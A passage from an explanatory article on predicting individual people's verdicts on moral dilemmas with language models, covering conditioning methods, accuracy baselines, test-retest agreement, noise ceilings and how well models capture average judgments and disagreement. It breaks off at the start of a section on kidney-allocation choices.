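# Language-model prediction of individual people's verdicts on moral dilemmas

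## What does it mean to predict one person's moral verdict?

A person's moral verdict is their answer to a moral question about one case, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Researchers try to predict these verdicts with language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce or classify more text. They give the model the question and some information about the person, then compare its output with the answer the person actually gave.

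*Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a girlfriend to stay out of the apartment for a poker night. Suppose Dana finds this acceptable because people who live together still need evenings of their own, while Luis finds it unacceptable because a partner's needs come first. The model receives the story and a record of how Dana and Luis judged other quarrels, and must predict each person's verdict. If it predicts the more popular verdict for both, it will be right about exactly one of them, so to get both right it needs information that distinguishes Dana from Luis.

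### The task and its neighbours

Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, put the task in a formula. They worked with posts from Am I the Asshole, a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives and commenters reply that the poster was or was not in the wrong. Write d for the dilemma, a for the person who judges it and T for whatever else the model has about that person. The model then estimates

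P(v | d, a, T)

which is the probability of verdict v given the dilemma, the person and the extra information. In their experiments T was a collection of the person's comments on other posts. Supplying such information, in the prompt or by further training, is called conditioning. A held-out dilemma is one where the researchers keep the target person's answer from the model and use it to score the prediction.

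Without a and T, the model can only estimate how people in general judge the dilemma. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on 14 choices between two patients who need the same donor kidney. People chose the less popular patient in about 17% of their answers. Eight language models from 2024 and 2025, each run through the choices 60 times, gave their own less frequent answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time, so sampling one model repeatedly does not reproduce the variation among people. Even if a model matched the 17% exactly, that would not show which people chose the less popular patient.

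If the model also sees what the person wrote about the dilemma, it is interpreting an existing verdict rather than predicting one. Plepi and colleagues tested small text encoders of the time on both tasks, after removing explicit verdict phrases from the comments. On posts absent from the training data, their best model recovered 84.2% of verdicts with the comment and 69.6% without it. Scores obtained with the comment shouldn't be treated as evidence of prediction, though they sometimes are.

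Predicting verdicts also differs from judging well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object to treating verdict prediction as a measure of moral competence. They draw an analogy with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The objection is a good one, but the task here requires reproducing errors. If Luis's verdict is confused or unfair, the correct prediction is that same verdict.

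### Ways of conditioning a model

The most direct method is to put past verdicts in the prompt. In a second experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 kidney choices. The prompt listed 20 of these with the person's selections and instructed the model to respond as if that person were deciding; the other 20 were held out. The models gained little. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 60.5% without the examples to 57.2% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 58.5% to 64.2%. A small neural network fitted separately to each person's 20 verdicts reached 82.4%, which means that the examples did contain the information. (The comparison flatters the small network somewhat, since a kidney choice boils down to a few numbers per patient and a quarrel told in prose does not.)

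Some people have left far more verdicts than a prompt can usefully hold, so the researcher has to select among them. Lee and Goldwasser studied the eight most active commenters on the Reddit forum, each with well over a thousand verdicts. For every new post, their system retrieves the five most relevant past comments by the same commenter and puts them in GPT-4o's prompt. They tested several definitions of relevance. One version picks comments on similar situations. Another adds similar situations in which the commenter decided the other way. For a post about not paying for a daughter's wedding, the model might also see that this commenter once accepted a refusal to pay, after the daughter had cancelled an earlier wedding. A further version matches posts by the values in conflict, which can connect a wedding to a dispute about money. As controls, they also tried random comments by the same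 person and random comments by other people.

A profile gives the model a description of a person in place of a record of their past judgments. The simplest kind lists demographics such as age, gender, education and political party. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes a richer kind, in which a model summarizes someone's values from their past ratings. On four large datasets, these profiles kept over 70% of the predictive information in the ratings. They also held more predictive information than demographics on four of the five datasets where both were available.

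An interview gives the model the person's own account of their life. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. In the version of the study that uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, the prompt contains the transcript and an instruction to imitate the person, and the model answers survey questions on politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. Few of these questions are moral dilemmas like the poker night, so the study is indirect evidence about predicting a person's moral verdicts.

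Finally, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on verdicts. One person's verdicts make a small training set, but a model trained on many people's verdicts may learn the group's tendencies and miss the individual's. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a 2026 conference paper, Deng, Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first train BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 120 people's yes-or-no answers to everyday dilemmas, and then train a separate copy for each participant on roughly 200 of that participant's answers. The personal copies scored 63.4% on individuals' answers, compared with 60.2% for the group model. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a more compact design, in which everyone shares one network and each person gets only a small added layer. Its participants label which moral values a tweet expresses instead of judging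 dilemmas, but the method would carry over.

### Scores and baselines

Accuracy is the share of held-out verdicts that the model gets right. Suppose Dana judges eight of ten held-out dilemmas acceptable and two unacceptable. A model that outputs "acceptable" for all ten has an accuracy of 80%, even though it misses both of the verdicts where Dana objects.

Macro F1 can distinguish a model that always predicts "acceptable" from one that identifies some of the cases Dana found unacceptable, even when both have the same accuracy. It combines precision and recall for each verdict. For "unacceptable", precision is the fraction of the cases the model marks unacceptable that Dana also found unacceptable, and recall is the fraction of the cases Dana found unacceptable that the model also marks unacceptable. The F1 score for a verdict is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1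 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The model that always predicts "acceptable" has an F1 of 0.89 on "acceptable" and 0 on "unacceptable", so its macro F1 is 0.44. A model that marks two cases unacceptable, one rightly and one wrongly, also has an accuracy of 80%, but its macro F1 is 0.69.

Correlation can be used when people rate cases on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their level. If Luis rates four dilemmas 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model predicts 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is two points too high. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a real example, though with average ratings rather than individual ones. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated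 60 situations, and their ratings correlated highly with the averages from 940 people but clearly differed from those averages in 52 of the situations.

People do not always repeat their own answers, so no predictor can count on a perfect score. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. A score is informative only if it exceeds what a trivial predictor would get. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer in the data, and the per-person majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the answer that each person gives most often. Suppose Dana finds nine of ten dilemmas acceptable and Luis finds four of ten acceptable. Always predicting "acceptable", the more common answer, is right in 13 of 20 cases, or 65%. Predicting "acceptable" for Dana and "unacceptable" for Luis is right in 15, or 75%. A model that scores 70% beats the majority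 baseline but not the per-person one, so it may provide less information about Dana and Luis than the fact that she is lenient and he is strict.

The gap between the two baselines can be wide. In Lee and Goldwasser's data, about 66% of all verdicts are "acceptable", but for two of the eight commenters the figure is over 92%. Because always predicting "acceptable" would be right that often for these two, Lee and Goldwasser report macro F1 and give it separately for them.

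Baselines also need checking against the measure in use. One method that Plepi and colleagues tried puts a random sample of the person's comments before the post. On people absent from training, it scored 70.2% accuracy and a macro F1 of 41.2%, exactly what a model would score by always answering "not in the wrong". The paper gives a macro F1 baseline of 50%, which is the score for guessing randomly in proportion to the two verdicts. A reader who compares 41.2% with 50% could therefore think the method does worse than a constant answer, when the two score the same.

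### New people and new dilemmas

Researchers can hold out data in two ways, which measure different things. An unseen-person test uses people who are absent from the training data, though that data may include other people's answers to the same cases. An unseen-dilemma test uses cases for which the training data includes no one's answers.

Plepi and colleagues ran both tests on the same Reddit data. Their simplest strong method represents each commenter by the average of the numerical representations of their past comments. Its accuracy was 86.0% on new people, far above the majority baseline of 70%, but 66.5% on new posts, below the baseline of 71%. Its macro F1 on new posts, 56.2%, was still above that of a constant answer. The method probably did better on new people because the model had already learned how other commenters judged each post, in which case much of the 86% would come from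 knowledge about the posts. Testing on new people and new posts at once would require discarding verdicts, because the commenters and posts in this dataset form one connected network.

The survey data of Park and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, reached 75.2% accuracy on new people after fine-tuning on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it had to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% with the target person's interview and survey in its prompt, but without training on the other participants' answers. Always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question gives 59.3%. This majority baseline requires knowing how other people answered each question, which nobody knows for a new dilemma.

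The unseen-person test suits someone who has a thousand completed questionnaires and wants to predict the next person's answers, while the unseen-dilemma test suits someone who wants to know what Luis would think of a quarrel that broke out this morning. With public data, it is hard to guarantee that a dilemma is unseen, because a model's training text may include the forum thread and its verdicts. Kilov and colleagues raise the same worry about published moral vignettes in general.

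### Who wants such predictions

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose a personalised moral adviser called iSAGE. Users would choose text about themselves, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas, and a language model would be fine-tuned on it, possibly along with behavioural data. When a user asked for advice, iSAGE would answer roughly that a person with their record of choices puts values x and y above z, and would therefore probably choose a over b. It would also give its confidence and the factors behind the answer. In their example, Alex, who cares deeply about family, takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE would point out that she is visiting her parents less and less often.

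Giubilini and colleagues argue that earlier proposals for artificial advisers treat a person's values as fixed, or rely on introspection to find them. They think values are partly formed by choices and experience, and that people learn what they value partly by observing what they do. A documented record can help by correcting a self-serving memory. But changing values make it harder to predict from past verdicts. The more Alex's values shift, the less her record reveals about her next verdict, and the system has to tell a change of mind from noise. Giubilini and colleagues want iSAGE to track such shifts over time, but they call forecasting future ones highly speculative. They also concede that users might lose confidence in their self-understanding, and that a prediction might fulfil itself. If Alex hears that she is now the kind of person who puts career first and acts on it, the forecast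 will look accurate. The proposal is theoretical. The evidence they cite concerns related abilities, such as inferring preferences about investment risk, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested these in personal moral guidance.

Others want predictions for decisions that the person cannot make or has not been asked to make. A related proposal, the personalised patient preference predictor, would estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Social scientists want to pilot survey questions and interventions on simulated participants, and errors about individuals matter less to them if the group statistics are accurate. Designers of AI systems that need approval from a human overseer before acting could use predicted verdicts to spare the overseer many questions. Alex can reject a prediction about herself, but the incapacitated patient cannot, and neither can an overseer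 if the system acts on the prediction without asking.

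## How consistently do people judge the same dilemma twice?

If Dana finds the poker night acceptable on Monday and unacceptable on Thursday, a model that gives one fixed answer for her will be wrong on one of those days. People who switch often are therefore hard to predict, however much information a model has about them. Researchers measure how common switching is by asking the same person about the same case twice. The share of questions that get the same answer both times is called the test-retest agreement.

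### Repeated kidney choices

The most detailed evidence comes from hypothetical choices about which of two patients should get a kidney, like those in Dickerson and colleagues' experiments. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices per session. Six of the choices appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides of the screen and shuffled the order of the facts about them to make repeats harder to recognise.

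The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people's repeated answers to three easy choices and three hard ones. On the easy ones, over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and individuals rarely changed their answers. On the hard ones, a person's more frequent answer made up 86% to 88% of their answers on average, though some people split their answers evenly and others never switched. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six choices. In the smaller study, with 19 people and simpler patient descriptions, that average was 90% to 95% on the three choices meant to be hard, but only one of them divided the participants much.

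*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Six choices appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four facts favoured each patient. Depending on the choice, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average.

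Both studies report how often people give their own most frequent answer. This figure is never lower than test-retest agreement and is usually higher. Someone who picks the same patient 80% of the time scores 80%, but two of their answers, given independently, match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The measure also overstates consistency when there are few repetitions. A person who tossed a coin every time would score 66% on average after six repetitions and 62% after ten, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

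People mostly switched on close calls. Both teams estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact about a patient, using a standard model of paired choices:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = sum over all facts of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the person picks patient A over patient B. If the sum is near zero, the person is about as likely to pick one as the other, and if it is 2.2, they pick A about 90% of the time. On the hard choices in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people whose sum was further from zero were more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The number of differences between the patients mattered less. In one easy choice the patients differed on all five facts, as in the hard choices, yet people were 99% consistent. Keswani and colleagues also found more switching on choices that were close for the person,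 and among people who took more facts into account.

Repeating six choices reveals little about whether a person's whole way of choosing holds steady. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Some of that disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices, since models of an artificial chooser who followed a fixed rule without exception agreed on 88.6%. Models of different people agreed on 73.4%, so by this measure people resembled their earlier selves only a little more than they resembled each other. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the models of different people each had all of a person's sessions to learn from, which should make their predictions less erratic.)

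### Other dilemmas and longer gaps

Evidence from sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving several people means causing another person's death, suggests that people are no steadier when they judge a story than when they choose between two patients. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, changed their answer about whether the agent should make the sacrifice when they were asked again about a week later.

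*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which are deliberately difficult, were similarly stable on three measures to answers to items from two questionnaires about general moral views. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes people see as moral last better than others, even after allowing for how certain people are and how important the topic is to them, though the effect varied by topic. But a firm attitude to a topic doesn't always produce a firm verdict on a particular case. Luis, for example, can firmly believe that partners come first and still be unsure whether one poker night violates that principle.

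A person's average over many verdicts is steadier than any single verdict because random switches in opposite directions partly cancel out. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), 122 adults judged sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart, and their average judgments correlated at 0.66 between sessions. In two further studies, people made 32 judgments each, and the combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent. A researcher can therefore tell quite reliably that one person accepts such sacrifices more readily than another, but still not know how either will judge the next dilemma.

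Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, asked a panel to judge several dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. The result would be the same if nobody had changed their verdict or if 15% of people had switched in each direction, so it doesn't show how often individuals switched.

None of these studies asked people to judge the same everyday quarrel, like the poker night, twice. Their results make it plausible that people change their verdict on perhaps one such case in ten, and more often on close calls, but the rate could be quite different.

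### From agreement to a noise ceiling

Suppose that Dana says yes to a case with probability p whenever someone asks, regardless of what she said before. Two of her answers match if both are yes, which has probability p², or if both are no, which has probability (1 − p)². Her agreement with herself on this case is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible predictor knows p but has no way to know which answer Dana will give today. It always names her more likely answer and is right with probability

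m = max(p, 1 − p)

This m is the noise ceiling for the case, and it is never lower than a. The agreement can be written as a = m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m). Since 1 − m is at most m, the second term is at most (1 − m) × m, so the total is at most m. A predictor that always picks Dana's more likely answer is wrong only when she gives the less likely one. Using her answer from last week as the prediction adds a second source of error, because that answer might itself have been the less likely one.

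Solving the equation for m gives m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For a single case, then, agreement determines the ceiling exactly. Over many cases it does not. If A is the average agreement and C the average ceiling, then

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

C equals A when Dana is either completely certain or completely torn on every case, because agreement and ceiling are both 1 when she is certain and both one half when she is torn. C reaches the upper limit when she is equally unsure about all the cases. Otherwise, C falls between the two limits, because the square-root curve bends downwards.

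The same average agreement can correspond to different ceilings on prediction accuracy. If Dana gives her usual answer with probability 0.9 on every case, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the ceiling is 0.90. If she is instead certain about 64% of the cases and flips a coin on the other 36%, agreement is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82, but the ceiling is also 0.82. A researcher who has asked her only twice about each case and knows only the overall agreement cannot tell these situations apart. The range of possible ceilings narrows as people become more consistent. It runs from 0.70 to 0.82 at an agreement of 0.70, but only from 0.95 to 0.97 at an agreement of 0.95.

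Test-retest agreement is thus not a strict ceiling, although researchers often treat it as one when they calculate normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest agreement. If Dana gives her usual answer 90% of the time on every case, her test-retest agreement is 0.82, and a model with an accuracy of 0.88 has a normalised accuracy of 0.88 / 0.82 = 1.07. The model can exceed 1 without any deep insight into Dana because it gives her usual answer more reliably than she does. The same holds when questions have more than two possible answers, so the 79.5% two-week agreement in Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans is not a hard limit either.

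Asking more than twice avoids much of this problem. With ten or twenty answers to the same case, a researcher can distinguish random answering from a mild leaning and estimate m directly. The kidney studies did this, since the share of answers that match a person's most frequent answer estimates m. For the three hard choices in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, the ceiling is therefore about 86% to 88%, or slightly less after correcting for chance, which makes people who answer at random look more consistent than they are.

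### Memory, carelessness and changes of mind

The derivation assumes that Dana considers each case afresh and that p stays the same. Real participants can violate both assumptions, which causes errors in different directions.

Agreement rises when people remember a case and repeat their earlier verdict. Suppose Dana's agreement would be 0.82 if she judged every case afresh, which gives an upper limit of 0.90 under the formula, but she recognises 30% of the cases and repeats what she said before. Her measured agreement rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.82 = 0.874, and the upper limit rises to 0.93, although her verdict on a new case is no easier to predict. The kidney studies disguised their repeats among dozens of other choices for this reason, but a memorable story about a runaway trolley is harder to disguise.

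Real changes of mind lower agreement, and the formula treats them as noise, so it underestimates how accurate a predictor could be. Suppose Luis firmly judges ten cases unacceptable, has a long talk with a friend, and a week later firmly judges two of them acceptable. His agreement is 0.80, for which the formula gives a ceiling between 0.80 and 0.89. But a predictor given information about the talk and its effect could have been right about every case on both occasions.

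Finally, careless answers look like moral uncertainty. Suppose Dana has a firm view on every case but clicks at random on a tenth of the questions. Half of those clicks will match her view by chance, so she gives her real verdict 95% of the time, and her two answers to the same question agree about 90.5% of the time. Someone who is slightly unsure about every case would produce the same numbers. The 95% ceiling on accuracy is right for predicting Dana's clicks but too low for predicting what she thinks, and a model is also marked wrong when it disagrees with her slips.

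Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of switching in the kidney studies. Both teams discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues also made people confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and participants went back to change their answer in under 2% of cases. Leaving out quick answers did not make the remaining ones more consistent. On the hard choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer than when they gave it (an average of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one choice), as one would expect if they found the decision difficult. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, however, the people who were least consistent overall took less time than another group that also switched often, so haste could explain part of their switching.

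Separating noise from a change of mind is harder. Asking a third time helps, because a change made for a reason should normally last. The research on sacrificial dilemmas that found 8% to 20% of people reversing themselves included a third session, and those who had switched between the first two were more likely than others to switch again. Fewer than a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their mind through thought or discussion. Rehren likewise found that reasons did not easily explain the changes he observed. These results suggest that most switching over a week or two is noise. However, people do not always know why they changed an answer, and the balance could be very different over several years.

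Keswani and colleagues also looked for lasting change by training predictors on one session and testing them on later ones. If p stays the same, a predictor's error rate should not depend on how much time has passed. But for the 153 least consistent participants, the errors of small neural networks trained on each person's choices grew as the number of later choices increased, and the growth was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. So these people's judgments probably drifted somewhat, as well as varying at random. The networks were also wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, a 2019 language model fine-tuned on the pooled answers of all participants, but GPT-2 had a higher error rate than the networks in every group.

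Over the sessions, the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the one fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be mental fatigue, in which case a predictor should ignore the later answers. People could also have worked out what they cared about by making choices, in which case the later answers are the better guide. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot settle which it was, and that people need to be asked for their reasons. They are right, and the problem affects anyone who compiles a person's past verdicts, because if two of Luis's answers contradict each other, the record does not show which one he would stand by.

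### Ratings on a scale

When people rate cases on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation between the two sessions instead of an agreement rate, and the ceiling takes another form. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable part T and random noise E that differs from session to session. The correlation between two sessions, called the reliability, is then the stable part's share of the total variance:

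r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

The best possible predictor outputs T itself. Its output correlates with one session's ratings at √r, because only the ratings contain noise. With a reliability of 0.66, as in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, the ceiling is √0.66, or about 0.81. A model whose predictions correlated with one session's ratings at 0.75 would exceed the correlation between the two sessions (0.66) but fall short of the ceiling.

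The reliability of 0.66 is for people's average judgments, so the ceiling of 0.81 is for predicting those averages. Single ratings are noisier, so their ceiling is lower. Memory and changes of mind distort reliability in the same way they distort agreement.

### How much of the headroom does a model close?

A high normalised accuracy can be misleading even when the ceiling is right, because it leaves out the baseline. Headroom is the distance between a baseline and the noise ceiling. The share of it that a model closes is

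(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

This is 0 for a model that matches the baseline, 1 for one that reaches the ceiling, and negative for one that does worse than the baseline.

Suppose Dana's test-retest agreement is 0.82, her ceiling is 0.90, and always guessing "acceptable" for her is right 74% of the time. A model predicts her verdicts with an accuracy of 0.76. Its normalised accuracy is 0.76 / 0.82 = 0.93, but this is weak evidence that it has learned much about her, because the constant guess has a normalised accuracy of 0.74 / 0.82 = 0.90. The model gains only two of the 16 percentage points between the constant guess and her ceiling, or 12.5%. If her ceiling were 0.82, the same two points would be 25% of the gap. Since this share depends heavily on the ceiling, which two rounds of answers cannot determine precisely, it is safer to give it as a range.

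In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, always predicting the more popular patient would be right for 63%, 53% and 72% of answers to the three hard kidney choices. People gave their own usual answer 86%, 86% and 88% of the time, so knowing the person could add between 16 and 34 percentage points of accuracy. On the three easy choices, the popular answer was right more than 99% of the time, so a model could score almost perfectly without knowing anything about the individual.

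## How far does knowing the average judgment get a predictor?

A model can know how people in general judge a case without knowing anything about any particular person. The best-known evidence that models have this general knowledge comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which compared moral ratings from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, with people's average ratings of 464 scenarios. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. After seeing 16 other scenarios, the model gave ratings that correlated with the human averages at 0.95.

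The researchers called this result an anecdote and concluded that models could help psychologists refine ideas, pilot questions and check findings, but not replace human participants. They argued that each model can act as only one participant, because models approximate average judgments better than they capture variation. They also noticed that the model made mistakes in cases with competing intuitions. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not.

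### What a high correlation measures

The high correlation has held up with newer models. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), which shares three authors with the 2023 paper, Dillion, Liu and colleagues asked 727 Americans to rate 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from the earlier collection and half were new. The correlations between the models' ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.97 for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

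As in the Ohio State comparison, a model with a high correlation could still make sizeable errors. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in the 2026 study, but its typical (root-mean-square) error was one point on the nine-point scale. The smaller Qwen-3-32B had a lower error, about 0.75. By comparison, when the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into random halves, the halves' mean ratings differed by 0.23 points on average.

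The correlation also depends on how much the scenarios differ from one another. If S is the standard deviation of the human averages across scenarios, E is the standard deviation of the model's errors, and the errors are unrelated to the averages, then

r = S / √(S² + E²)

With S = 2.5 and E = 0.8, the correlation is 0.95. If the researcher keeps only scenarios that people on average find neither very good nor very bad, S might fall to 0.5. With E still at 0.8, the correlation would then be 0.53, even though the model estimates averages just as accurately.

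Opinions about family life probably span a narrower range than reactions to theft and rescue, which may explain the weaker correlations on a survey about family and gender roles. In the same 2026 study, GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answers to 36 questions correlated with the real averages at 0.68 for all 32 countries combined and at 0.60 for individual countries. For the combined averages, its typical error was half a point on scales such as 1 to 5, about as large relative to the scale as GPT-5's error on the moral scenarios.

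### From the average to the individual

A model can know the average judgment on every dilemma and still mispredict many individual verdicts. If 100 people judge 50 dilemmas and each dilemma splits them 70 to 30, a model that knows only the splits does best by always predicting the majority's verdict. It is then right for 70 of the 100 people on each dilemma, so its accuracy is 70%. Its estimates of the averages would still correlate perfectly with the real ones, as long as the majority approves in some dilemmas and disapproves in others.

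That 70% is an average over people, and the model is more accurate for those with common opinions. If Dana sides with the majority on 45 of the 50 dilemmas and Luis on 25, the model is right about her 90% of the time and about him 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin flip.

A model that reproduces the variation among people can predict individuals less accurately than one that always gives the majority's verdict. If 70% of people give the same verdict on a dilemma, a model that always gives that verdict is right 70% of the time. A model that answers at random, giving the majority's verdict 70% of the time, matches the split among people. But it is right about a given person only when both give the majority's verdict or both give the minority's, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, 12 percentage points less often.

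How much knowing about the person could improve a prediction depends on why people's verdicts split. If 70 people firmly hold one view and 30 firmly hold the other, a predictor who knew everyone's view would be right every time. If instead all 100 people are undecided and each gives the majority's verdict with a probability of 0.7, nobody can beat 70%, however much they know about Dana. A single round of answers looks the same in both cases. The repeated kidney choices fell between these extremes, because people gave their own usual answer more often than they gave the popular one, but not every time.

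### Do models know how divided people are?

The 70/30 example assumes that the model can accurately predict the split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can, using 1,618 real dilemmas from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole. One poster, for instance, asks whether it is okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dilemmas come with 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

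The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical framing, partly because models tended to side with the narrator of the original posts even when almost no commenters did. They also discarded any retelling that GPT-4o-mini identified as forum material in at least one of three checks, which left 7.2% of the posts. This reduces the risk that a model has memorised the thread, but can't rule it out.

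They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and measured the gap

Δ = |share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable"|

If 55% of people find the refusal to pay acceptable and the model answers "acceptable" every time, the gap (Δ) is 0.45. The best single models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, had average gaps of 0.23 to 0.25. Drawing the answers from a mixture of models reduced the average gap to 0.22. The models matched people well on dilemmas where more than 90% of people gave the same verdict, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.3 for the mixture.

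Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only where people largely agree. But part of the drop in performance where people disagree results from the measure itself. A model that always gives the majority's verdict would have a gap of about 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do, so its gap grows with disagreement even though it never picks the less popular side. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so this model's average gap would be about 0.25. A coin flip on every dilemma would also average about 0.25, with its largest gaps where people agree. The average gap is therefore a poor measure of how often a model names the more popular verdict, which is what matters for guessing an individual's answer.

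The researchers narrowed the gap by giving the model a different set of weighted values, such as autonomy or compassion, for each answer. They drew these sets at random from the values people mention when they discuss similar topics. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 further dilemmas not used to build the list of values. Random answers could not achieve this, because they would do badly on the dilemmas where people agree. But to predict Luis's verdict, the model would need his values instead of a random set.

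### Asking for the spread directly

Asking a model the same question hundreds of times may be a poor way to measure what information it has about human disagreement, because a person who is sure that 70% of people favour something does not oppose it 30% of the time when asked repeatedly. Dillion and colleagues (2026) therefore compared repeated questioning with asking the model directly for the spread of human answers. In one version, the model estimated the share of people who would choose each point on the scale. In another, it estimated the mean and standard deviation, which the researchers used to construct a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the ends of the scale.

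They scored the results by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical. With two possible answers, this equals the Δ of Russo and colleagues. For GPT-5, the distance was 0.54 when they asked for a rating 500 times and 0.27 when they asked once for the proportions. The average over GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-3-32B was 0.61 with repeated questioning, 0.42 with proportions, and 0.33 with the mean and standard deviation. The weaker models had trouble giving proportions, and Qwen gave usable ones for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. On the family survey, GPT-4.1's distance for all countries combined fell from 0.52 to 0.13 when it stated proportions.

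So models contain more information about human disagreement than their repeated answers show, although a distance of 0.27 still means that more than a quarter of the answers are in the wrong place. Models can also predict to some extent which scenarios divide people. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real values at 0.53, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such estimates are useful even to a predictor that has no information about Dana. It can guess her verdict with some confidence if it expects a 95/5 split, but should treat its guess as hardly better than chance if it expects 55/45.

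Models were much worse at estimating their own error. The researchers asked the three GPT models how confident they were in their moral ratings and compared the answers with the distance between each rating and the human average. GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to its error (a correlation of −0.02). GPT-4o-mini tended to be further off when it was more confident (0.20). Only GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to be closer to the average when it was more confident, and the relationship was weak (−0.21).

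The wording of the question may be part of the reason. The model was asked to rate the scenario itself and then state its confidence in that rating, and one can be confident in a moral opinion without expecting most people to share it. GPT-5's stated proportions did tend to be closer to people's answers when it was more confident, with a correlation of −0.39 between confidence and distance. But results were mixed on the family survey, even though the models were asked there for their confidence in an estimate of people's average answer. For answers from individual countries, GPT-4.1's confidence had no reliable relation to its error, and Llama 3.3 70B's had a weak one (−0.22). A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to consult a person. An estimate of how much people disagree looks somewhat better, though it can't reveal that Luis has an unusual view on a matter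 where nearly everyone else agrees.

### Kidney choices and the wrong majority

In the example, a model that misjudges which side the majority takes is right about only 30% of people instead of 70%. Dickerson and colleagues found such errors on trade-offs in the kidney study they presented in June 2026. They described eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. In earlier research, 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers gave the same pairs to language models from 2024 and 2025, running each model 30 times.

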